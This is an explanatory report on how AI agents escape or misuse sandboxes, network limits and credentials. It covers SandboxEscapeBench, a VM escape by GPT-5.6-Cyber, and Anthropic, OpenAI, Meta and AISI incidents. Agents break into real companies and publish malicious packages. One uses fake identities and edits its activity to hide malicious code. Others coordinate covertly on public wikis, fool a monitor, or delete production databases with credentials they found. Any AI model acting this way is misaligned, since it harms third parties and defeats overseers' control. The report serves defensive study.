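In their update, Marchand and colleagues write that Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on 24 November 2025, succeeded on 56 percent of samples. Their original text gives 49 percent, and their full table gives 52 percent. They also write in the update that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, solved every task at least once.

The three figures for Opus 4.5 can be reconciled. The table's rates and confidence intervals imply that it succeeded in 44 of 84 scored attempts, or 52 percent. Dividing 44 by all 90 planned attempts gives 49 percent, so the original text probably counts the six unscored attempts as failures. Opus 4.5 also solved 10 of the 18 tasks at least once, or 56 percent, which is the figure to compare with Mythos Preview's 100 percent. The fair comparison per attempt is 52 percent for Opus 4.5 and 84 percent for Mythos Preview.

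Even these comparisons change both the model and the token budget, because Mythos Preview had 40 times as many tokens per attempt as Opus 4.5. That is more than five doublings, and each should have helped. Opus 4.5 never had the larger budget, so the gap at equal budgets is unknown. Mythos Preview is easier to compare with the other three newer models, because all four had 100 million tokens. The other three succeeded in 64 to 68 percent of attempts and never at level 4, so a large budget alone did not produce Mythos Preview's results.

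In the longer attempts, agents also failed in a new way, by breaking their own sandbox while trying a destructive attack. They could then run no more commands, so they could not fetch the flag. These crashes accounted for all 14 of Mythos Preview's failures and 47 to 65 percent of the other three models' failures. They typically came early in an attempt. Sometimes the whole virtual machine stopped responding, usually after an attack on its kernel.

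Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because, in real use, it would attract attention and end the agent's access. This is reasonable for judging the danger of an escape, but it makes the scores less useful as a measure of skill. Mythos Preview scored 30 percent at level 4, well below its 87 percent at level 5, and fragile test machines may explain this as much as difficult problems do. A failed escape can still crash the machine, which also matters to its owner.

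### What the benchmark cannot show

The 84 percent success rate comes from a benchmark whose designers put a fault in every container. The prompt told the agent to get out and gave it a respectable reason. Nobody was monitoring the attempts, so the agent did not have to hide its actions. The rate therefore does not mean that 84 percent of agents would escape from their containers, and Marchand and colleagues warn against treating their results as the likelihood of a break-in on a defended system. They also excluded attacks on hypervisors, so the results do not apply to virtual machines.

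Other features of the benchmark probably made escape harder than necessary. The agents were simple, with no web search or memory between attempts, and better tools might have raised their scores. The benchmark also used a fixed set of weaknesses. AISI notes that every successful breakout in the first round used an already disclosed weakness, and it keeps a private set of tasks for its own testing.

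SandboxEscapeBench measures whether an agent can get through a weak boundary. The Siren tests, in which nobody asked the agents to escape, come closer to measuring whether an agent will try.

During the benchmark's development, models found four routes to the flag that the designers had not intended. The designers closed them, then checked the transcripts of successful attempts for others. The designers were specialists building a sandbox to study escapes, so an ordinary programmer who sets up a container in an afternoon will probably miss more faults.

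Marchand and colleagues advise developers to treat a standard Docker container as insufficient by default. They cite older guidance from the NCSC, which recommends a hypervisor as the minimum and a container inside it to remove unneeded privileges.

### Attacks on sandboxes with no planted weakness

Before releasing Mythos Preview to selected partners, Anthropic gave an early version to outside testers. According to Anthropic's system card, this version was very good at using known flaws and bad settings to escape its sandbox. In a harder test, it found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date software. Anthropic describes the results as a lower bound on the model's ability, because its performance was still improving when it reached the token limit.

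ExploitBench tests whether models can attack V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. It has 41 environments, each with a known V8 flaw. V8 has an internal sandbox that limits what an attacker can do after triggering a flaw. Anthropic reports that all the models tested could reach or trigger the flaws, but only models since Opus 4.6 made any progress in building an attack inside the sandbox. The next large step was escaping the sandbox, and Mythos Preview did distinctly better at this than the other models.

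By August 2026, a model had escaped from an up-to-date virtual machine. Trail of Bits, a security company with early access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber, describes the experiment in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026). One of its engineers told the model to break out of an ordinary virtual machine on a Linux computer and read a flag on the host. The engineer credits it with three escapes, though the first was incomplete. About an hour in, the model tried an attack it had written for a recently disclosed flaw in the host's kernel, and the whole computer froze.

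The engineer then installed the latest kernel available for that version of the operating system. This time the model got out through the component that connects the virtual machine to the network. The operating system's supplier was still shipping a version of that component with two flaws that the component's developers had already fixed. One was on the public lists of vulnerabilities. The developers had not marked the other as a security problem, so nothing had prompted the supplier to pass on the fix.

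For the last round, the engineer rebuilt the virtualisation software from the newest source code and left out every unneeded feature. The model worked for about 12 hours at a time and abandoned several failed approaches before it escaped by combining four flaws. Three of the flaws were previously unknown, and the fourth had a fix that had not yet reached the engineer's version of the operating system.

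This was one engineer's experiment on one computer, and some of the conditions favoured the model. The operating system was an older release, and the engineer had switched off some protections against processor flaws, though the model could not turn those flaws into a reliable attack. The engineer expected crashes, so the model started on the host, with access to the virtual machine. It may have learned things about the host that a confined agent would have to guess. These conditions do not account for the three previously unknown flaws, two of which were in virtualisation software built from the latest source.

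The experiment also shows that installing fixes quickly is not enough. An owner who applies every update on the day it arrives is still exposed while the supplier prepares it, and may stay exposed indefinitely if nobody has recognised the flaw as a security problem. Human attackers have always been able to search for fixes that have not yet reached users, but slowly. Trail of Bits expects a capable agent to find them quickly and write an attack for the machine it is on.

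The engineer also tested GPT-5.6-Cyber against Firecracker, a microVM system with few simulated devices. The model again froze the computer, using kernel flaws that already had fixes, but it did not escape. Few published tests come this close to comparing two designs against the same attacker, and the result favours the smaller design. The evidence is still very thin, because one failed attempt is compatible with a success rate of up to 95 percent by the exact form of the rule of three. The engineer also thinks the model might have succeeded with more time.

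In a less detailed report, Anthropic writes that an outside partner saw another recent model, Claude Mythos 5.1, exploit a sandbox flaw to read files outside its environment. The company rated the incident as low severity.

### When a model does more than the test asks

The best-known escape test took place inside Anthropic before it announced Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's system card, a simulated user told an earlier version of the model, which was working on a secured sandbox computer, to try to escape and send a message to the researcher in charge. The sandbox could contact only a few approved services, but the model gained broad internet access. The researcher learned of its success from an unexpected email.

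Up to that point, the model had done what the user asked. It then posted details of its method, without being asked, on several hard-to-find but public websites, apparently to demonstrate its success. Anthropic considered this more worrying than the escape. Publishing the method could help other people or agents get past the same boundary.

The Next Web's *Anthropic’s most capable AI escaped its sandbox and emailed a researcher* (2026) covers the breakout, the email and the postings, but does not mention that the model was told to escape, so readers could easily conclude that it decided to break out by itself. The test is evidence that the model was able to escape and used poor judgement afterwards, but not that it wished to get free.

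The model that escaped didn't reach any of Anthropic's internal systems. It also showed no ability to get at its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which it would need to operate independently of the company. The computers that ran the model and held its weights were separate from the sandbox.

Anthropic's ordinary use of the model gave more direct evidence of what it would do without being told to escape. Earlier versions tried a number of times to get around their sandboxes or gain extra permissions to finish a task, occasionally after the surrounding software had warned them not to work around an obstacle. Some attempts succeeded. Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to complete its assigned work by unwanted means, not pursuing a hidden goal. The company saw no equally severe behaviour in the final version, which had received further training.

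An agent can also do harm without escaping. IT Brief UK reports that in 122 runs of seven models, AISI found 19 out-of-scope actions, some directed at real people and organisations, although no agent left its sandbox.

Anthropic's routine tests had not prepared it for the incidents with Mythos Preview. It ran automated checks of the model's behaviour throughout training, but these could not easily reproduce the long sessions on networked computers in which the incidents occurred. Every version looked safer than other recent models on tests that measured a model's tendencies separately from its abilities. Anthropic says it did not know how much risk the early versions posed when it first gave them to its own staff.

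## Network limits and the connections left open

The sandbox that Claude Mythos Preview broke out of in Anthropic's test was supposed to contact only a few approved services. Most agents' sandboxes have some connection like this, and a hypervisor does little to control how an agent uses it. Other controls determine which machines the agent can reach. Several of the incidents that companies disclosed in the summer of 2026 happened because somebody had left these controls open, by mistake or on purpose.

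### Firewalls, segments and intermediary servers

Computers on a network exchange data in packets. Each packet carries its destination address and a port number, which usually indicates the type of service, such as web pages or email. A firewall on the route checks each packet against a list of rules and either passes it on or discards it.

The most important firewall rule is the default, which covers traffic that no other rule mentions. If the default allows traffic and the owner forgets to block a file-sharing site, the agent can reach the site and nothing looks wrong. If the default blocks traffic, forgetting a site can at worst stop a tool from working, and somebody will soon complain. Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default as part of a security drive that began in April 2026.

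Firewalls also divide networks into segments. Machines can usually contact others in their segment directly, but traffic between segments has to pass through a firewall, so an intruder who takes over one machine can easily reach only the others in its segment. Anthropic ran its cyber evaluations on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data. When Claude got onto the internet from some of these tests, the danger was to other organisations. Segments mainly protect the network's owner, while outbound limits also protect everyone else. The owner may not notice for a long time that an outbound limit has failed, because the damage happens elsewhere.

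A firewall can most simply enforce a list of allowed destinations by numerical address, but a website's address can change, and thousands of unrelated sites may share one address at a large hosting company. Owners therefore often prefer to list sites by name and enforce the list with an intermediary server, or proxy. The agent asks the proxy for a page, and the proxy checks the site's name against the list, fetches the page over its own connection and passes it back. A firewall still has to block every other route out of the sandbox, because a program can ignore its proxy setting.

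Most web traffic is encrypted, so an ordinary proxy can see which site the agent is contacting but not what it sends there. Some owners let the proxy decrypt the traffic so that it can enforce finer rules, such as letting the agent download files from a site but not upload any. This takes more work to maintain, and the proxy becomes a valuable target for attackers because it can read all the traffic it decrypts.

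### Why some connection usually stays open

An agent fixing a fault in a company's software usually needs a connection to the model maker's servers at every step, because the model runs there. It also needs the company's code and probably some free software libraries from a public registry. Being able to search the web will help it a lot if the fault involves an unfamiliar error message.

Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to let the sandbox connect only to the model by default, and to check this before every evaluation. This is close to the least access a sandbox can have when the model runs outside it. It is enough for a self-contained puzzle, but most paid work needs more connections.

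Each additional connection can carry more than its owner intended, because a list of permitted destinations controls where data goes, not what it contains. OpenAI, for example, gave models in training access to an internal service for installing software packages. It had not enabled internet access or communication between agents in many of the training environments. The agents nevertheless coordinated through a shared message board, which the package service made possible, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

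Reading a web page also sends information out, because the request has to specify the page. Fortune (2026) describes tens of thousands of requests for a single campus news page at Vanderbilt University, which a researcher linked to OpenAI's agents. The requests contained one user's access key and queries about FBI crime data, all of which ended up in a public log.

Limiting how much data a channel can carry, as Lampson suggested, helps protect large secrets but not small ones. At 1,000 bytes an hour, an agent would need about 114 years to send out a one-gigabyte database, but less than two minutes to send a 32-byte access key.

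### Air gaps and Stuxnet

The strictest network limit is an air gap, meaning no wired or wireless connection to the outside. An agent behind an air gap needs its model there too, so the owner must have the model's weights and the hardware to run it. People still have to bring in updates and take out results, often on removable drives.

Stuxnet is the best-known example of a program crossing an air gap. A Belarusian security company discovered this worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer) in June 2010. It targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, whose control systems had no internet connection. Stuxnet could spread on USB drives, using previously unknown flaws in Windows. Symantec, an American security company, traced many of the infections back to five organisations in Iran. Investigators think staff or contractors carried the worm into the plant, probably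 without knowing.

Inside the plant, Stuxnet changed the speed of the centrifuges that enrich uranium, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that the worm may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. The attackers needed no live connection to the plant because the worm carried its instructions. It also spread far beyond its target. By late September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60 percent of them in Iran.

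Researchers and journalists widely attribute Stuxnet, an attack from outside, to the United States and Israel, which had resources that few attackers can match. An agent trying to get out would have to use the same carriers in the other direction, perhaps by writing a file that someone later opens on a connected computer or by persuading a person to take something out. One success by powerful states isn't enough to estimate how often air gaps fail, but it shows that an owner who disconnects a system from the network still has to control what people carry in and out.

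Owners can reduce the traffic with a data diode, a device that physically allows data to flow in only one direction. A diode pointing inwards lets an agent receive updates but send nothing back. Most owners want the agent's results, so they need another way to get them out.

### Anthropic's four incidents

Irregular, an outside cybersecurity testing company, built the evaluations in which all four of Anthropic's incidents took place. Each evaluation was a capture-the-flag exercise with a fictional target. The prompts wrongly told Claude that it had no internet access and did not say which systems were in scope. Neither company knew about the misconfiguration until July 2026.

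Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents, involving six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed. According to Anthropic, Claude used basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords and services that required no login, and found no complex flaws.

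Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. Claude had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and broke in. It took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. According to Anthropic's later assessment, Claude also deleted records. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on.

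In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public registry of Python software. It went to considerable effort to open an account there, and even tried to find money to pay for a phone number. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One was a security company's malware scanner, which leaked credentials that Claude then used to get into the company's database. Claude had not targeted this company and did not know it existed.

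Early in that run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then concluded that its surroundings were simulated, partly because it took the year shown on the computers, 2026, as a sign of staging. When automated scanners began to install the package, it interpreted them as part of the exercise.

In the last of the six runs, an internal research model could not reach its fictional target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It later noticed that the application belonged to an account unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

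The first review relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts and missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task. A preliminary assessment found it no more severe than the other three.

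### The search of 481 million transcripts

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including those from training environments and the logs of agents working for other agents. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2 percent), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

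The search found all four known cases, which is encouraging, but four is a small test. By the exact form of the rule of three, a search that finds four out of four could still miss up to 53 percent of such incidents. The uncertainty may be larger because Anthropic already knew what these four looked like when it designed the search. The reviewer was also a Claude model, and Mythos 5's reasoning fooled one of Anthropic's monitors in tests.

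The result also leaves out milder cases. In a separate check of recent internal evaluations, Anthropic found that models had used various sandbox misconfigurations, though none led to a break-in outside the sandbox. An estimate of how often boundaries are open would need to include these cases too.

Testing the boundary directly would have been much easier than searching transcripts afterwards. Before the first run, a tester can try to reach a few outside addresses from inside the sandbox. This takes minutes and protects every run that uses the same settings. A failed attempt shows only that one route is closed, so Anthropic also recommends having the model probe the sandbox under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox.

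### Anthropic's first and second readings

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its makers intend). It reasonably argued that the prompts gave Claude false information about the network, and that cyber exercises often contain realistic details, so a realistic target is not clear evidence that anything is wrong. Anthropic also noted that only the newest of the three models stopped, which suggested that models might be improving.

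By the end of August, Anthropic had published a fuller assessment that added two problems with the models, biased reasoning and recklessness, to the operational one. Claude tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing, and it kept pursuing its task when this could cause harm. Anthropic also regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements about them.

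The change is based largely on experiments in which researchers restarted a model partway through an incident, sometimes after editing the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer to Mythos 5 that it was on the real internet, it mentioned possible harm more often but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In another test, researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of the original's actions one at a time, without the history of the run. The copies were much more likely than the original to interpret these results as signs of a real system.

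By contrast, Opus 4.7 had assumed that the real company was in scope, and it attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal model stopped, but this may have been luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns. These results remove much of the support for the July suggestion that newer models respond better, although newer models did cause harm less often in Anthropic's later simulations.

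These experiments are limited because a model's written reasoning does not include everything that influences its actions. Anthropic also describes the evidence from inside the models as weak. Anthropic has given METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation.

Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The misconfiguration let Claude reach real companies, and its biased reasoning helps explain why it attacked them. That bias gives owners less reason to hope that a capable model will notice an open boundary and hold back. These models had many hours to notice, and only one stopped because it concluded that its target was real.

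Anthropic now also advises testers to specify in their prompts which systems are in scope, and to write "You should not access the internet" rather than tell the model that it has no access. The instruction still applies if the boundary fails, whereas falsely telling the model it has no access gives it a reason to doubt what it sees.

### The same weakness at OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that its models had also been wrongly told they had no internet access during capture-the-flag tests in Irregular's environment. A fictional target again shared its name with a real domain, and a model broke into the real website and used credentials it found. Irregular identified no effect beyond that site's own data. The account closely resembles the Opus 4.7 incident, though neither company names the target.

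Meta disclosed a similar case in early August. A model it was developing had hacked an outside system after an independent testing company mistakenly left internet access open, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report that Rep. Lieu's office republished.

Three companies reported this kind of failure within about a week, but at least two of them used the same supplier, and one misunderstanding about one set of machines accounts for several incidents. The number of incidents is therefore weak evidence of how many testing environments are open, though the incidents do show that one supplier's mistake can affect more than one company.

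### AISI's tests with internet access

AISI's incident occurred while the institute was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. It had deliberately allowed live internet access so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models between 25 and 28 July 2026.

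In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test. In the most serious case, an agent based on Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

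AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and contained the incident within about an hour. The team detected it through general monitoring, because AISI had not built anything to monitor the evaluation while it ran.

No agent broke out of its virtual machine, and AISI found no attempt to do so or to attack AISI's own systems. This is weak evidence that the virtual machines are secure, because the agents had little reason to attack them. Everything they needed was on the internet, which they could already reach. AISI concludes that good containment should not depend on a model choosing not to test its boundaries.

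Internet access was open in every run, so the results give a rough idea of how often agents misuse an open connection. Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs (21 percent), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3 percent). The other five models did not in their combined 44 runs. These rates apply only to a hard hacking task with the filters off.

The runs were also not fully independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site for sharing code, offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and reused accounts and materials it had left behind. OpenAI adds that GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another company's agent had left in public. AISI had isolated the agents from its other systems, but agents that can write to the same public website can communicate through it.

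AISI had not explicitly told the agents how they could use the internet. OpenAI notes that the prompt did identify the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, so the agents had more guidance than Claude did in Irregular's tests. A faulty prompt in some runs also led agents to think they could not solve the task within the rules. But some agents went out of scope even when they had all the instructions they needed to solve it properly.

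AISI says it accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough as models improved. It already used finer network controls in its other evaluations and is now building them into its cyber ranges. Staff will have to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default.

### The German wiki

OpenAI's agents were supposed to read the internet but not write to it, according to independent researchers quoted in *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026). The agents used a connection meant for reading to write to DseWiki, a little-used German site for programmers that anyone can edit.

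The agents first tried to edit a group of German wikis on 11 May 2026 and first succeeded on 24 May, according to the technology site tbreak. Activity rose sharply in June, when they began to address one another and pool their answers to test questions. Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) reports more than 15,000 edits, and AFP's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026) reports about 18,000 messages. The agents also shared ways around OpenAI's restrictions. When a moderator started deleting their pages, they made backups.

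The evidence linking the agents to OpenAI was circumstantial at first. About half of the agents had chosen names that suggested a connection with the company, and much of the traffic in the server logs came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. The researchers also saw repeated visits by OpenAI employees after the episode. The day after the Reuters report, OpenAI confirmed the link in a statement that refers to "our agents" writing to several internet sites. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces the statement in full.

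OpenAI had known about the incident for weeks but confirmed it publicly only after the Reuters story, although Fortune (2026) reports that the European Commission had received an incident report. OpenAI says it did not disclose the incident because it considered the behaviour similar to cases it had already described. It also says the field has no clear standard for reporting such events, which is a reasonable point, since the agents had not stolen data or broken into the wiki as far as its statement indicates. But without a public report, the owners of other sites did not know what to look for.

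Researchers soon found that agents had also made nearly 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, leaving links to help each other with tasks, and had traded more than 100 messages on simple text-sharing sites. In October, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that OpenAI's agents had made unpublished edits to Wikipedia pages (Greig, 2026). Some of the edits were apparently meant to make a citation tool fetch data from other sites. Agents also tried to use a public note-taking service in the same way, but failed.

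A list of allowed destinations offers little protection against this last kind of misuse. If an approved site will fetch pages for its visitors, an agent may be able to use it to reach destinations that are not on the list. To prevent this, the owner would have to know every feature of every approved site, including features added later.

A read-only rule is also hard to enforce by filtering destinations, because a wiki accepts edits at the same address where it serves pages. A proxy that can read the traffic can block the kinds of request that normally submit text. It may still let through requests like those at Vanderbilt, which looked like ordinary reading but wrote to a public log. The safest way to let an agent read is to give it a copy of the pages it needs, stored on the owner's network. The copy will be incomplete and gradually go out of date, but the agent's requests for pages never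 leave that network.

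## Accounts, credentials and permissions as boundaries

Even an agent that reads stored copies of web pages usually has to log in to a service such as a code repository, a database or a mailbox. Network controls determine whether it can reach the service, and the permissions on its account determine what it can do there.

### From identity to action

An account limits what an agent can do on a service. The agent has an identity, which is a name the service recognises, such as "report-agent". With each request, the agent sends a credential (a password, key or token) to prove that identity. The service then performs a permission check, comparing the request with what the owner allows that identity to do. If the permissions cover the request, the service carries out the action. Otherwise, it returns an error. The check runs on the service's own computers, where an agent in a sandbox normally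 cannot tamper with it.

The owner has to decide how much access to give an agent. Under the principle of least privilege (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), a program gets only the access its job requires. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) explains that companies settled for permissions by role because nobody could reset a person's access for every task. A bookkeeper therefore keeps the right to issue refunds even when there are none to issue. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can read it and work out new permissions for each task.

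*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) defines least privilege at five levels: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs a given tool, the details of the request, how much data comes back, and what authority a helper agent inherits. The details of the request matter because a general permission to send email covers both replying to a colleague and sending a copy of the payroll to a stranger.

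Owners can also issue short-lived credentials, which expire after minutes or hours. A one-hour key stolen from a log file stops working within the hour, while a one-year key could remain useful to the thief for up to a year. Careful software teams also keep separate accounts for testing and for production, the live system that customers use. If the test account has no rights in production, a mistake made with it cannot affect real data.

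### A boundary that follows the credential

A sandbox confines whatever code runs inside it, even code that holds an administrator's password, whereas an account's limits apply wherever its credential is used. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes the usual kind of credential as a bearer secret, which gives the same access to anyone who holds it. The agent, any program it starts and other code on the same machine can read the secret, and it works from anywhere.

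A service therefore treats an agent that obtains a stronger credential as inside the boundary. If the owner never meant the agent to have those rights, using them is a crossing but not an escape, because the permission check worked as designed. Such crossings are hard to detect. *Agent Authenticator* points out that a service cannot distinguish an agent's actions from those of the person whose credential it uses, so the log of a damaging session may look like an engineer's ordinary work.

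### One permission too many

Suppose an online shop asks a coding agent to find out why its sales report shows the wrong totals. The agent needs to read the test database, which contains invented orders. An engineer sets up the agent's account by copying the role of an older tool, and that role includes the right to delete the production database. Nobody notices, because the agent reads test data for weeks without trouble.

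The agent concludes that the test data is corrupt and decides to delete the test database and rebuild it. But its settings file contains the address of the production database, so the agent sends the deletion request there, using its own key. The service verifies the key, confirms that the account has permission to delete the database, and deletes it. The sandbox stays intact, and the network filter allows the request because the database service is on its approved list.

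The permission check passed because the agent's identity and rights were in order. It had no information about the task or about which database the agent thought it was deleting. A short-lived key would not have helped, because the agent needed it for only a few seconds. If the account had been limited to reading the test database, the same mistake would have produced an error message. The agent may need to rebuild the test data, in which case the owner could add the right to delete there and nowhere else.

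### Damage within granted permissions

In July 2025, an AI agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. Lemkin was building an app on Replit, which provides its own coding agent and database. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he had worked with the agent for nine days on a database of business contacts and then told it to "freeze" the code. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the deletion happened during the freeze. *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (The Register, 2025) adds that Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission.

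The freeze was an instruction, and the agent evidently still had the access it needed to delete the database. Lemkin seems to have believed the agent when it replied that nobody could undo the deletion. But Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that covers database changes, as The Stack pointed out, and Replit recovered the data.

According to a Financial Times report relayed by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, Amazon engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes in December 2025, and it chose to delete and recreate an environment. The Financial Times said this interrupted a customer system for 13 hours. Amazon says the event was brief, affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions, and resulted from a misconfigured role, not from AI. It told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", as quoted by The Decoder.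 Even in Amazon's version, then, an account had too much access. The company has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report from July, describes a case much like the shop example. Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for the test one and destroyed it, and backups restored only part of the data. Antipov treats the case as a lesson in the harm that unrestricted rights can cause.

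Anthropic has confirmed similar behaviour in its own staff's work with Claude. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents in which the agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted shared branches of code, and in which it tried to change the structure of a production database. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes near misses. In one, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 groups of containers and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors, but an automated check blocked the commands. In another, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. Agents can therefore create overly broad permissions as well as misuse them.

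### Credentials that agents found

The PocketOS case of April 2026 looks similar to Replit's but had a different cause. PocketOS makes software that rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, blames a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. The agent found an access token in a file unrelated to its task. The token was meant for managing web domains, but it could also delete production data. The agent used it to delete the database and its backups in nine seconds, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), and the outage lasted 30 hours.

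The hosting company, Railway, confirmed the deletion in its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway recovered the data, widened a policy that delays deletions by 48 hours, and is reconsidering what its tokens should permit.

Tighter permissions on the agent's own account would have protected Lemkin's database but not PocketOS, where the agent used a token that nobody had given it for the task. PocketOS needed to narrow the token's permissions or store the token where the agent could not read it. A delay on deletions helps in both cases because it works regardless of who holds which credential.

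Anthropic distinguishes honest mistakes, such as mistaking a shared resource for a test one, from overeager behaviour, such as using a credential the agent happened to find. In one of its examples, an agent could not log in partway through a task and began searching settings files for other tokens without asking. Exposed and shared credentials also contributed to OpenAI's July 2026 incident.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* argues that nobody can misuse a credential that the owner never issued, however capable the agent is. This is true of that credential, but these cases qualify the claim because the agent may find another one that can do the same thing.

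### How common excess permissions and exposed credentials are

Owners rarely achieve least privilege. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a study of 447,000 GitHub workflows, which are scripts that build and test software automatically. The study found that 99.8 percent had more permissions than they needed. This figure doesn't measure how serious the problem is, because a workflow with one harmless extra permission counts the same as one that can delete everything.

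*SkillScope* (2026) examined agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that users add to an agent. It confirmed excess privilege in 6,590 of 68,312 skills, just under 10 percent. This is much lower than the figure for workflows, but the two studies measured different things, and *SkillScope* left out about 1,700 suspected cases it could not confirm.

Agents also tend to use excess permissions, which a person might leave unused for years. In a test with 544 scenarios, which *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* also cites, 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool more than 30 percent of the time when a less privileged one would have been enough.

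Many credentials are also exposed. *Agent Authenticator* cites a survey that found 28.65 million newly leaked secrets on public GitHub pages in 2025. Configuration files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to tools, contained 24,008 secrets, of which 2,117 (9 percent) were valid. A separate analysis of 5,205 MCP servers found that 53 percent relied on fixed keys or personal tokens. Only 8.5 percent used OAuth, a standard for granting a program limited access without giving it the user's password.

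AI tools may be adding to the leaks. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) searched 17,022 skills for credentials that developers had written directly into the code. About 72 percent of the cases it found showed signs of AI-assisted development. That share is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the other skills show the same signs.

### The gap between checking and using a permission

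A service checks a permission at one moment and the agent uses it at another. If something changes in between, the agent may do something the owner would no longer allow. Rashidi's July 2026 review of execution-security research identifies several forms of this time-of-check to time-of-use problem. An agent may read a web page and then act on it after the page has changed. An owner may grant a right for one part of a job and forget to withdraw it when that part is finished. A tool may behave differently from the description that the agent's software approved when they first connected.

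Checking again just before acting narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Rashidi describes a benchmark of 66 tasks on which three defences together reduced the share of runs with such a flaw from 12 to 8 percent. Another project gives the agent a separate token for each part of a job and cancels the token when that part ends.

Some harmful actions pass even a perfectly timed check, because the agent has permission to take them even though nobody requested them. One study in the review counted agents' unrequested actions in about 7,500 trials of ordinary tasks. Claude Code took none when the prompt stated what it was authorised to do, but without that statement the rate was 17.1 percent. Rashidi found no access-control paper that addresses this problem.

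Every enforcement method in the review also works only if the owner wrote the rules correctly. A study of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands, collected from GitHub, found that between 69 and 98.6 percent had gaps, depending on the kind of gap. Lists of permitted actions are safer because, like firewalls that block by default, they block anything the owner forgot to list.

Researchers mostly study isolation and access control separately. Five papers in the review propose isolation designs and six propose permission systems, but none compares the two approaches on a shared test. Rashidi suggests that new mechanisms are easier to publish than comparisons. The two groups of papers also measure different failures. Isolation tests check whether code escapes its sandbox, so the agent that deleted the shop's database would pass. Permission tests check for requests that the rules should have stopped,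 but may not check whether the agent could take over the machine that enforces those rules.

None of the review's 39 papers compares how much damage a stronger sandbox and a narrower account would prevent, so an owner with a week to work on security cannot use them to choose between the two. The review's search was not exhaustive, and other papers may make this comparison.

### Whether human approval closes the gap

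Many agents ask a person to approve each risky action before taking it. The person knows what the task is for, so their review could supply context that the permission check lacks. In practice, people approve many actions they never requested.

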